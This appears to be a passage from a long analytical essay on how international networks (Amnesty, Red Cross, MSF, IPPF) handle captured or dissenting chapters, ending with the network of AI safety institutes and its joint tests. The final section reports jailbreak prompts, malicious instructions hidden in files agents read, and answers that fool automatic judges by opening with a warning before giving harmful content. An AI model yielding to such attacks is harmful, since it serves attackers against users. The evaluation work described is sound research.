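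The Swedish union had shared many of the complaints but stayed, and so was able to take part when the same congress expelled the Russian union. The Swedish union's president, Ulrika Hyllert, said that IFJ could not have organisations "so close to the state", according to *Russian Union of Journalists Expelled from International Federation of Journalists* (2026), a report by NUJU, one of the Ukrainian unions. Excluding organisations close to the state is too broad as a general rule, since it would exclude Ethiopia's council and every Red Cross society. It makes more sense for journalists' unions, which exist largely to defend members against governments.

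### Rules that make capture harder

Amnesty formerly banned members from working on abuses in their own country, with exceptions for only a few subjects, such as refugees and the abolition of the death penalty. A German group, for example, would write letters for a prisoner in Brazil. The ban was one of the strictest preventive rules of any campaign. It protected members from their own governments and also the movement's impartiality, since no government could easily dismiss a report on its prisons as the work of the domestic opposition.

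The rule also gave a government less reason to capture its national chapter, because the chapter couldn't publish anything about that government. But a chapter still had votes, access to the Secretariat and a respected name, which a government could find useful. In 2017 the newspaper Haaretz used Israeli archives to show that the foreign ministry had given money and guidance to the leaders of Amnesty's Israeli chapter in the 1970s. The rule didn't protect the centre either. In 1966 Amnesty's founder, Peter Benenson, accepted secret money from the British government to help prisoners and their families in Rhodesia, which contributed to the crisis that ended his leadership.

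Amnesty relaxed the rule in stages as it grew. People who joined in countries with serious abuses often wanted to change their own country first, and a chapter that kept quiet about them looked timid or complicit. The wider mission added to the pressure, because campaigns for health care or against discrimination depend largely on domestic lawmakers. Amnesty eventually compromised by allowing research at home under the Secretariat's quality control. This is sensible, but it depends on the Secretariat being willing to accept that a local researcher is right.

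The NGO Federation of Nepal, one of the bodies in ICNL's study, has a narrower rule that other networks could copy more easily. Its leaders can't belong to a political party, and they lose their posts if they accept a government job or appointment. Several member organisations said that informal party ties still affected trust in the federation. The rule can't remove those ties, but it gives members a clear reason to dismiss a leader who becomes a minister's adviser, without having to prove that the leader takes orders from the minister.

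A network could treat money similarly by requiring each chapter to report any funder that provides more than, say, a third of its income. Banning such funding outright would be a mistake because it would harm chapters in poor countries most, and ICNL found that several representative bodies with little state money competed with their own members for foreign grants. A chapter above that threshold could instead publish the contract and show how it would survive if the funder left.

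### Keep a captured member or exclude it?

The case for keeping a captured chapter is that a network has more influence over a member that still attends its meetings. Decent people inside the chapter keep their foreign contacts, and the centre keeps its access to the country. The case for excluding the chapter is that membership makes it respectable. Its leaders can tell the public at home that colleagues around the world accept them, and they may also help to run the network. VSquare reported that Pavel Savchuk, the president of the Russian Red Cross, won a seat on IFRC's 20-member board in the summer of 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine had begun.

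The Russian Red Cross is the best current example of engagement. The chapter had repeatedly worked with We Are Together, a volunteer network that supports soldiers' families and collects donations for the army, including drones. One local leader posed in a Red Cross vest with a banner calling for victory. The Russian Red Cross told IFRC that it took no part in campaigns to supply military equipment. In April 2024, IFRC set up an oversight body instead of suspending the chapter, according to Euromaidan Press' *Red Cross chooses not to suspend Russian membership* (2024).

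By October 2025, IFRC (2025) was confident that the Russian Red Cross had taken its recommendations seriously. The society had renewed its ethics committee, trained staff in protecting children, adopted a policy for checking partners and ended some partnerships. These are real changes, and IFRC still had a permanent presence in Russia, where the society helps displaced people. But IFRC verified the progress itself and did not name the partnerships that had ended, so outsiders can't tell whether the society has cut ties with We Are Together. A year earlier, Ukraine's human rights ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, had complained that the oversight group's report ignored evidence he had supplied (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ombudsman Lubinets* (2024)). Lubinets represents one side in the war, but the published update doesn't address his complaint.

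In the earlier model, a chapter takes care if it values its membership enough. Once a government controls the chapter, the outcome depends on how much the government values that membership. The chapter's staff may badly want to stay in the network and still be unable to comply, because they could lose their jobs or their freedom for defying the government. Solovyov said after the suspension that his union would stop paying its fees and that it had held no joint events with IFJ for a long time. Threatening to expel a union like that gives the centre almost no leverage. Soviet psychiatry was different by 1989, because Gorbachev's government wanted better relations with the West and would benefit from the WPA's approval.

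On the whole, the cases favour exclusion, mainly because it ends the chapter's claim to respectability. It has a poor record of changing the chapter's conduct. The Belarus Red Cross did not dismiss its leader to save its membership, and the Russian journalists' union responded to its expulsion by saying it had no intention of reconsidering its position (Bernama, 2026). Engagement did no better with the Soviet society, which stayed in the WPA for about twelve years after Bukovsky's appeal while the abuse continued. Keeping a captured member can also drive out independent ones, as happened at the IFJ. These cases may understate how well engagement works, because a chapter that changed course after a few private conversations would never become a famous case.

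The Red Cross has the strongest reason to make an exception, because people may go without help if it loses access to a country. A campaign that mostly publishes reports has much less to lose. But the Belarus case shows that a centre can suspend a chapter and still deal with the government directly.

Excluding a chapter also does less harm if the network keeps a place for people the government doesn't control. The WPA admitted an independent Russian association alongside the official one. The International Chess Federation suspended its Russian member in June 2026 over its activities in occupied regions but let individual Russians keep playing, according to Xinhua's *International Chess Federation temporarily suspends Russia's membership* (2026). IFJ promised to keep supporting independent Russian journalists when it suspended their official union. The union's IFJ membership had never offered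 much protection to Chentemirov and others whom the union had expelled.

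## Suspension, expulsion and splits

Most troubled chapters are not under a government's control and can still change course if the centre presses them. Before expelling a chapter, a network can give it a private warning, set up a support plan, withdraw funds or suspend it, roughly in that order.

### What fairness requires at each step

When the centre warns a chapter privately, it should say which rule the chapter has broken, what the evidence is and when it expects a change. The chapter should be able to reply before the warning goes on its record. If the chapter is willing to improve but lacks the money or skill, the centre can offer a support plan, which might include lending it an accountant. Both sides need to agree at the start how they will judge the result, because a chapter can complete every task in a vague plan and still fail.

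Withholding money tends to hurt junior staff and the people a chapter serves before it hurts the board that caused the trouble. The centre should therefore keep paying wages and other existing commitments, and tell the chapter what conditions it must meet to receive the rest.

Suspension temporarily removes a chapter's right to use the network's name and to vote. Because it is public, it can do lasting damage to a chapter later found innocent. Before being suspended, the chapter needs to see the evidence and answer it at a hearing in front of people who did not carry out the investigation. If its leaders are stealing money or threatening witnesses, the centre can reasonably suspend it at once and hold the hearing within weeks. Expulsion also requires published reasons and an appeal to a body that the board did not choose.

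A slow process gives the centre time to find out if it is wrong, but it also lets a stubborn chapter delay the outcome, so each step needs a deadline.

Amnesty's rules don't require sanctions to escalate in steps. Under the 2017 Statute of Amnesty International, the International Board can act against a chapter whenever it considers this necessary to protect the movement's reputation, integrity or operation, or because of local circumstances. The chapter can ask for a review through the Membership Review Committee, which the Global Assembly elects. The board's broad power lets it deal with problems nobody foresaw, but chapters can't tell from the rule what conduct would lose them their membership.

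### Comply, fight or leave

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving, which gives their complaints time to work. A complaint is also more effective if the person making it could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most about quality, who are also the organisation's best critics, may go first.

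A chapter that dislikes an order from the centre can also simply obey. Let d be what obeying would cost it and V, as before, the value of its membership. If it has to choose between obeying and leaving, it obeys when d is less than V. It will fight the order first if

s · min(d, V) > f

where s is the chance of winning, f is the cost of the fight, including any risk of punishment, and min(d, V) is the smaller of d and V. That smaller amount is what the chapter would save by winning.

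Suppose the centre of Safer Roads orders a chapter to drop a project that brings in €100,000, and a fight would cost the chapter €30,000 in travel, legal advice and goodwill. If membership is worth €300,000 to the chapter, it will fight if its chance of winning is above 30%, and otherwise obey. If membership is worth only €50,000, the chapter would rather leave than obey, and it will fight before leaving only if its chance of winning is above 60%.

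A rich chapter should therefore leave quite readily, although its money also improves its chance of winning the dispute, which may make leaving unnecessary. A poor chapter will usually obey, at least outwardly. The formula works less well for matters of conscience, because a chapter that thinks an order is deeply wrong may refuse it even when refusing makes no financial sense.

### Amnesty suspends its Israeli chapter

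On 6 January 2025, Amnesty International (2025) wrote to the board of its Israeli chapter, one of the movement's oldest, suspending the chapter for two years. The International Board alleged "endemic anti-Palestinian racism" within the chapter and accused it of trying to discredit Amnesty's research in public.

The International Board said it had raised concerns about racism in a letter in June 2022, and had written again in October 2024 after an investigation produced recommendations that July. It said the chapter had failed to act on any of this. It also cited the resignations of two sets of chairs and vice-chairs, in 2023 and 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post, Daniil Brodsky, one of those who resigned, wrote that the last members' assembly had "actively silenced" Palestinian voices and that a Palestinian board member had suffered racist humiliation there.

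The chapter denied the allegation. A staff member quoted in JNS's *Amnesty International suspends Israeli branch for two years* said that the chapter consulted both Arab and Jewish staff about its statements and reports. Insiders at Amnesty told The Jerusalem Post that they didn't believe the allegation either, and one claimed that the leadership had prepared it to justify the suspension. These sources were anonymous, so their accounts carry less weight than those of Brodsky and other former leaders, who gave their names. But Brodsky had just fallen out with the assembly over its decisions. The International Board's letter mentions the investigation but doesn't describe its findings, so an outsider can't judge from it whether "endemic" was fair.

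The facts of the other dispute are clearer. In December 2024 Amnesty concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. The Israeli chapter replied that Amnesty had not "sufficiently substantiated" this, though it thought Israel might have committed crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. A minority of the chapter's team accepted the finding. The chapter had also criticised Amnesty's 2022 report accusing Israel of apartheid. The International Board objected in particular that the chapter had issued a press release and held a public briefing before the genocide report came out, without consulting the Secretariat.

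One source told The Jerusalem Post that Amnesty had shown its chapters only the executive summary in advance, which was reportedly unusual. If both accounts are accurate, the chapter publicly criticised the report before it could read the full text, but the Secretariat had given it little chance to object in detail privately.

Another complaint was that the International Board had not consulted the chapter in a way that allowed a meaningful appeal. The letter offered an appeal within 30 days, but the suspension took effect on receipt. The chapter had received warnings about racism for two and a half years. The letter lists no comparable warnings about the chapter's public criticism of Amnesty's research, so the procedure looks much fairer on racism than on dissent. Because the International Board combined the two grounds, nobody can tell whether it would have suspended the chapter for dissent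 alone.

The chapter lost the right to use Amnesty's name and logo and to take part in its international meetings. The International Board also held back the first payment of 2025 until the Secretariat and the chapter agreed how much the chapter needed for salaries and other contracts. Bezalel Smotrich, Israel's finance minister, had ordered an inquiry into the chapter's tax benefits, and his office claimed that 80% of its budget came from Amnesty's headquarters. Smotrich opposes the chapter, but if the figure is roughly right, the chapter took a great financial risk by defying headquarters. According to Ynet's *Amnesty International suspends Israel chapter over 'racism' allegations*, the chapter's officials had threatened to close it unless relations with the leadership changed.

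A separate Review Committee was to consider whether the chapter had a future in Amnesty. Before any return, the chapter would have to carry out a "road map" to address both racism and its departures from Amnesty's policies. The International Board would assess its progress after one year and again during the second. The board also chooses the Review Committee's members, so the committee is less independent than the elected one that hears appeals. An interim chair signed the letter, only five months after the crisis over the board's leadership dominated the Global Assembly. In that position, the board would have been wise to leave more of the judgement to others.

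The two years end in January 2027. Amnesty does not appear to have announced the result of any appeal or review as of early December 2026.

### MSF expels its Greek chapter

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) expelled its Greek chapter for sending doctors to Serbia in 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. Reuters' *MSF Expels Greek Branch Over Help for Serbia* (1999) reported the expulsion on 21 October, although MSF dates it to November.

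The Greek chapter and the rest of the movement both appealed to MSF's principles. Impartiality means giving help according to need, and the Greek chapter took this to include a duty to people on both sides of the war. Operational independence means that MSF, rather than a government or an army, decides where it goes and whom it helps. The rest of the movement thought the chapter had given up that independence to get into Serbian territory. In *Violence against Kosovar Albanians, NATO's intervention 1998-1999*, a case study for MSF, Binet (2006) asks whether the duty to help both sides could justify a mission that sacrificed independence. This wording presupposes that the Greek mission did so, which puts the dispute largely in the movement's terms.

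Philippe Biberson, president of MSF's French chapter, defended common rules on practical grounds, saying that humanitarian action in wartime "is dangerous and endangers human lives". A soldier at a checkpoint who sees the MSF logo does not know which chapter sent the car, so if one chapter appears to have made a deal with his enemy, doctors from all the others may be in danger. AIM Press's *Greek Doctors With[out] Borders* criticised the Greek chapter for neglecting MSF's duty to speak out about the causes of suffering, including crimes against humanity.

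The chapter's president, Odysseas Boudouris, replied that MSF had its own problem with independence. He said that the movement's mostly Western European membership, its dependence on government funds and the attention of the international media influenced its view of Kosovo, according to a news report copied to a mailing list as *Greek Doctors Expelled from "Medecins Sans Frontieres" Over Help for Serbia*. He had a point, since several of the governments that fund humanitarian aid were fighting the war. Binet lists MSF's relationship with such countries, including their funding, among the dilemmas of the crisis. She also names Greece as a country with a political commitment in the conflict, so the chapter was not based in a neutral country either.

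The chapter kept working after its expulsion. In an Athens News report from the same mailing list, its spokesman, Thanasis Papamihos, said that the Greek state recognised the chapter under the Greek translation of "Doctors Without Borders" and that it would keep that name. The French chapter had already failed in court to stop the Belgian chapter from using the shared name, so MSF had some reason to avoid another lawsuit.

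The chapter returned after more than five years. MSF announced an agreement that licensed it to use all the movement's trademarks. The chapter had spent more than a year bringing its operations into the common support structure and in line with MSF's operational policy. At the time, it was working in Malawi, Zambia, Ethiopia, Armenia and the Palestinian territories, and handing over its projects in Serbia to other organisations. In the announcement, neither side admitted that it had been wrong in 1999. Leaving that out probably made agreement easier, because the chapter could accept rules for future missions without disowning the old one.

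### The Americas office leaves IPPF

The International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF) links national associations that provide contraception and other reproductive health care and campaign for access to it. In 2019 it faced allegations of sexual misconduct, fraud and bullying involving a former regional director for Africa, and claims that its leaders had approved hiring prostitutes at charity functions. Devex's *In wake of safeguarding scandal, IPPF approves organizational overhaul* reported that members in the Western Hemisphere threatened to leave unless the federation reformed. IPPF changed its global and regional governance over the following months, so the threat to leave may have given the members more influence.

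The regional office left anyway, sending IPPF a letter of withdrawal on the night of 31 July 2020 that the leaders of 19 of the region's 24 member associations had also signed. Two members of IPPF's board resigned. IPPF's *WHRO Withdrawal Update* (2020) called the letter "completely unexpected" and complained that nobody had consulted the federation. The complaint about the lack of notice was fair, but the idea of leaving can't have been a complete surprise after the previous year's threat.

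IPPF considered IPPF/WHR a regional office of the federation, but IPPF/WHR (2020) called itself an independent organisation that had worked "alongside" IPPF for more than sixty years. It said it had spent over a year rethinking its purpose, rejecting "patriarchal and colonial legacies" and redesigning its business and funding models to address shortfalls. IPPF's leaders credited their reforms of the centre with making the federation more agile and transparent, but the reforms had not persuaded the regional office that it needed a central body.

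Fewer members left than had signed the letter. According to IPPF's *Americas and the Caribbean* (2021), a board paper, fourteen associations left on 1 January 2021 and ten stayed, so at least five whose leaders had signed the letter did not leave with the office. The associations in Bolivia and Chile left. Colombia's Profamilia stayed and took over leadership of a regional centre for sex education from the Bolivian association. Leaving meant giving up IPPF's core funding, a much bigger step than signing a letter. The federation had also written to every association in the region in August and offered each a private conversation, which may have changed some minds. IPPF's *Financial statements 2020* (2020) mentioned the departure of only "a few" associations.

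IPPF had the departing associations agree to report their 2020 data before they received their final core grants, and all of them signed. Without those reports, IPPF might have lost 5% to 16% of its recorded global results for the year. The two offices were harder to separate. In March 2021 they were still arguing about transactions between them, and IPPF had not fully separated their computer systems.

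The dispute over the name lasted longer. IPPF told the office in August 2020 to stop using its brand, but the office had registered 24 variations of the IPPF trademark in at least six countries. By March 2021 Peru had granted protection to the office and Mexico had granted some to IPPF, while Colombia had yet to decide. American officials had rejected the office's applications for the full name but were still considering the initials. IPPF and the Planned Parenthood Federation of America divided the work of opposing these claims. The office was also merging with two American women's health groups under the name "IPPFWHR", so IPPF had to tell the public that it was not itself merging with them. On 29 October 2021, almost fifteen months after the split, the office announced that it had renamed itself Fòs Feminista and described itself as an alliance of more than 135 organisations (Fòs Feminista,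 2021).

### Who kept what

| | Amnesty Israel | MSF Greece | IPPF's Americas office |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it left | Suspended for two years from January 2025 | Expelled in autumn 1999 | Withdrew in summer 2020 |
| Name | Lost the right to use it | Said it would keep the Greek version | Used IPPF's initials until October 2021 |
| Money | Amnesty held back a payment | Could still fund missions in several countries | Kept at least one major funder |
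| People | Leaders had resigned before the suspension | Continued as an organisation | 14 of 24 associations left IPPF |
| Gap for the network | Up to two years | More than five years | Began in January 2021 in each country whose association left |

Fòs Feminista's funder in the table is the Hewlett Foundation, an American foundation whose page *Fòs Feminista* lists grants to the organisation under both its old and new names. IPPF said its donors remained supportive, so each side seems to have had its own funders after the split.

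None of the cases includes a measure of quality before and after. The Greek chapter's return shows that it accepted common rules, which may have made its missions safer, but it doesn't show that patients received better care. IPPF's reforms came before the split, so they can't count as a benefit of it.

The cost of an empty national seat is easier to estimate in the invented Safer Roads campaign. A chapter that neglects its standards costs the network €500,000 a year in expected scandals (a 5% chance of losing €10 million). Suppose its work is worth €800,000 a year to the network. Expelling it saves the €500,000 but loses the €800,000, so each year with an empty seat costs the network €300,000. A careful successor doing equally valuable work would cost €200,000 a year, half for checks and half in expected scandals, which is €300,000 less than the old chapter. Each year with the successor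 therefore makes up for one year with an empty seat. If the seat stays empty for five years, as Transparency International's did in the United States, the network breaks even ten years after the expulsion.

A network can shorten the gap after a split by looking for a successor early. Within eight months of its split, IPPF had identified at least nine potential members, six of them from an existing Caribbean affiliation. It planned to invite CEMOPLAF, an Ecuadorian association with 26 clinics that already earned 94% of its own income. That income made CEMOPLAF a strong recruit, but it also meant the centre would find it hard to discipline CEMOPLAF by withholding money. IPPF was also talking to CENESEX, Cuba's state institute for sex education, about becoming a partner. A network that recruits in a hurry may take on organisations that don't need its money or that answer to a government, so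 it still has to check new members properly. IPPF planned checks on the organisations it invited to become members.

### Can a chapter disagree in public?

Critics of Amnesty saw the Israeli suspension as a punishment for dissent. *Why Amnesty International Suspended Its Israel Branch*, a Council on Foreign Relations opinion piece, summed up Amnesty's response to the chapter's rejection of the genocide finding as "It kicked them out." This account ignores the possibility that the racism allegation would have justified suspension by itself. But the worry about dissent is reasonable, because a centre can be wrong, as Amnesty's dispute with its Ukrainian office showed.

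How much a network loses by silencing a chapter depends on how well the chapter can tell wrong findings from right ones. Suppose that one in ten of the centre's contested legal findings is wrong. A careful chapter objects to 60% of the wrong findings and 10% of the right ones. When it objects, the chance that the finding is wrong rises from 10% to 40%. That easily justifies a second look, though the centre is still more likely to be right. A chapter that defends its own country by reflex might object to 60% of the wrong findings and 50% of the right ones. Its objection raises the chance of error only to about 12%. The chapter's past objections can give the centre some idea of which kind of chapter it has, but only if the chapter felt free to make them.

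A network could protect dissent without giving up joint positions by treating policies and findings differently. Campaigning for the decriminalisation of sex work is a policy choice, so an assembly can reasonably ask chapters that lose the vote not to campaign against it. But a vote can't settle whether an army has committed genocide, because that is a question of fact and law, and a chapter that isn't persuaded should be able to say so.

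A chapter that disagrees with a Secretariat report should first have to raise its objections privately. It would see the full draft under embargo and receive written answers, a process that would have helped over Ukraine. If it still disagreed, it could publish its reasons after the report came out, clearly marked as its own view. It could not publicly criticise the report before the launch, misquote it or ask a government to ignore it. A panel from outside the Secretariat would decide whether a chapter had broken these rules, because the Secretariat wrote the report and has its own reputation to defend.

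Under such a rule, the Israeli chapter could have published its doubts about the genocide finding, but not before the report. The Secretariat would also have broken the rule if it showed chapters only a summary. This seems to call for a private warning, with a separate procedure for the allegation of racism, judged on its own evidence. The Greek doctors could have argued in the Athens newspapers that MSF was abandoning Serbian civilians, but they could not have sent their own mission, because a mission exposes colleagues to risks that an article does not.

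The rule would also have to apply equally to every chapter. The Free Press' *The Fight Inside Amnesty International over Its Hamas Report* describes how the directors of the Senegalese and Indonesian chapters emailed their counterparts around the world to object to a planned report on Hamas. Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, answered them with understanding and promised more analysis of the risks. The writer thinks they deserved a rebuke for politicising the work, but they had objected internally and before publication, which is what a network should want. The Israeli chapter needed the same opportunity to object internally before publication.

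The main drawback of protecting public dissent is that governments will use it. A minister accused of war crimes could quote the accuser's own local chapter in his defence, and a captured chapter could supply such quotations on request. Requiring chapters to give reasons that outsiders can check limits this abuse but won't prevent it. Yet suspending Amnesty's Israeli chapter didn't keep its disagreement quiet. The suspension led to a New York Post editorial that quoted a columnist accusing Amnesty of operating on "authoritarian principles", and to renewed coverage of the chapter's objections to the genocide report a month after the report came out.

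## The network of AI safety institutes

When Amnesty suspended its Israeli chapter, it could take away the chapter's name, its vote and part of its money. Nobody holds such powers in the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, whatever their official names. Ten of them launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, representing Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten still belong to it, but in December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

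The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) commits members to research on the risks of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Each commitment includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement contains no admission standard, peer review, sanction or common budget. The network's announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 mention none either, although an unpublished agreement could cover some of them. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from the American standards agency NIST, the network announced more than $11 million in funding at its launch, but this was for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images,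 and not for a secretariat.

The British institute comes closest to being the network's central body. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025 that the institute would become Network Coordinator. Its main task for 2026 was to turn what members had learned into best-practice documents, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It has no stated power to instruct another member. The post also filled a gap in leadership. Slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, show that the network had not settled who would chair it between the Paris summit of February 2025 and that July.

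The members' domestic powers differ greatly, so the same test result might support a fine in the EU but only a recommendation elsewhere. The EU's member, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act and can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Britain's institute began without legal powers over companies and relied on their agreement to test unreleased models. The American institute belongs to NIST, which sets standards but does not regulate. France's institute, INESIA, coordinates several existing public bodies. Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, for a joint test in early 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

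### Testing one model in several laboratories

The institutes' three joint testing exercises apply to AI part of the method that chemistry laboratories use to check one another. The laboratories analyse identical samples and compare their results, and a laboratory whose result is far from the rest then looks for a fault in its equipment or method.

The first exercise, in November 2024, tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. It covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. In a 14-language test, the American institute found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented the exercise as a way to explore testing methods. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported one lesson,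 that minor differences in how testers work can affect the results.

The second exercise, which ended in February 2025, examined whether models' safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or with breaches of privacy or copyright. Others were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A third model rated the answers, and people at the institutes who knew the languages checked its ratings. On average, the human annotators found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks.

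The automatic judge disagreed with the annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Its most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

The Japanese institute's figures show how much such mistakes matter. Its annotators read 800 answers to one set of prompts, 400 from each model, and found 111 unacceptable. The judge had accepted 59 of those 111 and had rejected no acceptable answers. For one of the models, the annotators found 20% of answers unacceptable and the judge found 10%. A government with a limit of 15% would have rejected that model on the annotators' figures and approved it on the judge's. The real gap may have been wider, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked.

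Annotators also disagreed with one another. Both models gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright enforcement, but only the French annotator thought the answers were detailed enough to act on. A Canadian annotator found that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* was no longer a useful test, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Still, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in the models' answers.

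Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing set-ups. This was the closest the exercise came to a true comparison of laboratories, but the main findings don't compare these results with Singapore's. In the Japanese institute's account, jailbreaks in Japanese succeeded against one model 64% of the time. In the main run, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the Japanese jailbreaks. The difference could come from the computing set-up, the scoring or both, and nobody published an explanation.

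### Agents, and faults in the tests themselves

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file it had to read. One agent behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. Two automatic judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

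A good score did not always mean that an agent was safe. One agent's score for handling sensitive information safely was eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that the agent scored higher because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The institute expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

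Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also notes. Two more models had to solve puzzles by breaking into deliberately flawed programs to find hidden strings of text. The three institutes started with the same settings, then each varied some of them. The choice of puzzle set affected success most. Neither extra instructions nor removing a tool made a significant difference. Making the output more random lowered one model's success but not the other's.

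In one of the two puzzle sets, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of faults in the test environment. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. The testers found this mistake by reading the records of what the agents had done. Repeating the test in another country would not have exposed it, because every laboratory would have used the same faulty puzzle.

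*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to work out who did what in the three exercises.

| Member | Exercises it helped to lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| EU, France, South Korea | 0 | 1 each |
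| Canada, Kenya | 0 | 0 |

These counts may understate some members' work, because the report on the first exercise names only those who led it. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because Canada was in much the same position. A member that only labels answers can challenge how another institute interprets them, but it can't tell whether the test ran properly.

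### What the 2026 guide settles

In February 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published eight points of agreement about testing. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose before they begin and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) turned some of these points into a practical guide for outside evaluators who run automated tests. In these tests, software, often another model, marks the answers. The network completed the guide around the time of its July meeting in Seoul.

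The guide's firmest advice is to mark all the models being compared by the same criteria with the same grader, and to check automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. That check would have caught the weak Japanese judge. The guide also advises evaluators to avoid tests on which all the leading models score about equally, and to consider whether the questions might have been in a model's training data.

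The guide is more flexible about how testers question a model. A prompt that works well for one model might not show what another can do, so a tester who wants each model's best performance may adapt the prompts and record every change. This is sensible, but two institutes could both follow the guide and still report different results for the same model. The guide also leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, which matters most to institutes with small budgets.

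It doesn't cover attacks on a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. It leaves most questions about agents to other publications. The institutes therefore can't use it to settle many of the disagreements in their second and third exercises.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next guidance documents will pay particular attention to agents. Three members have published papers on questions the network left open in February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems instead of models alone, and France's wrote about what to test first when money is short. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or let developers train their models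 on the test. Members have not yet agreed on how flexible report templates should be, or on whether a test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm.

### How "safety" left the title

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on bias or free speech. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it tasks that included guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In December the network also dropped "safety" from its name, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

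One interpretation is that two powerful members turned away from safety at home and led the network to do the same. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described the decision as a change of mandate as well as name. Officially, the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK government added that measurement would build the public trust that AI adoption depends on.

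The network's earlier work partly supports the official reading. Its first exercise was about methods of measurement, even though the network still had "safety" in its name. Common testing practices were also one of its founding aims, and the 2026 guide is the first substantial document to provide them. A capability test can also serve as a safety test, since it can show whether a model would be useful to a hacker.

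But the work did change. The founding statement said the institutes would help people understand the risks of advanced AI and "minimize harm". The guide describes its readers as crucial to "supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". It excludes safeguards, the main subject of the second exercise, and the interpretation of tests, which was one of the founding tasks. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025. The papers by Vij, Seah and their colleagues came out under the new name in January 2026, but they report tests from before the change.

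There is less evidence that the United States led the way. Its institute took no part in the third exercise, although the testers used code it had written for one of the puzzle sets. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* also announced the February agreement, which shows that the institute had not left the network. Because the guide also builds on a NIST document, the American institute has influence over the common method, but the members have not disclosed who proposed the new name.

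The renaming itself passes the earlier test for mission drift. The governments announced it openly, were entitled to decide it, and could reverse it at any meeting, since the founding statement requires no special majority. Their reasons were the weakest part, because encouraging AI adoption is a different purpose from reducing its harms, and the announcement didn't explain how members should choose when the two conflict.

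The future of the work on safeguards is less clear. According to the guide, the network may address the excluded topics later. If the next few guides and exercises also leave them out, the members will have drifted from their founding mission by dropping part of it without ever deciding to.

### A member that nobody can expel

Transparency International can enforce conditions on the chapters that use its name, but nobody licenses the name "AI safety institute". Britain and the United States dropped it without asking the other members of the network, and any government could give it to a new office. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the quality of an institute's tests from its name.

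Expulsion would also have little effect. The other members could stop inviting an institute to meetings, but it would keep its staff, its budget and whatever legal powers its government had given it. IPPF looked for a better successor in the same country after its split, but the network couldn't do this because only the government can decide who tests AI on its behalf. The value of membership, V in the earlier model, is probably small for the British institute, which already supplies many of the network's methods. It may be larger for Kenya's, which gets to work on tests it has not run itself.

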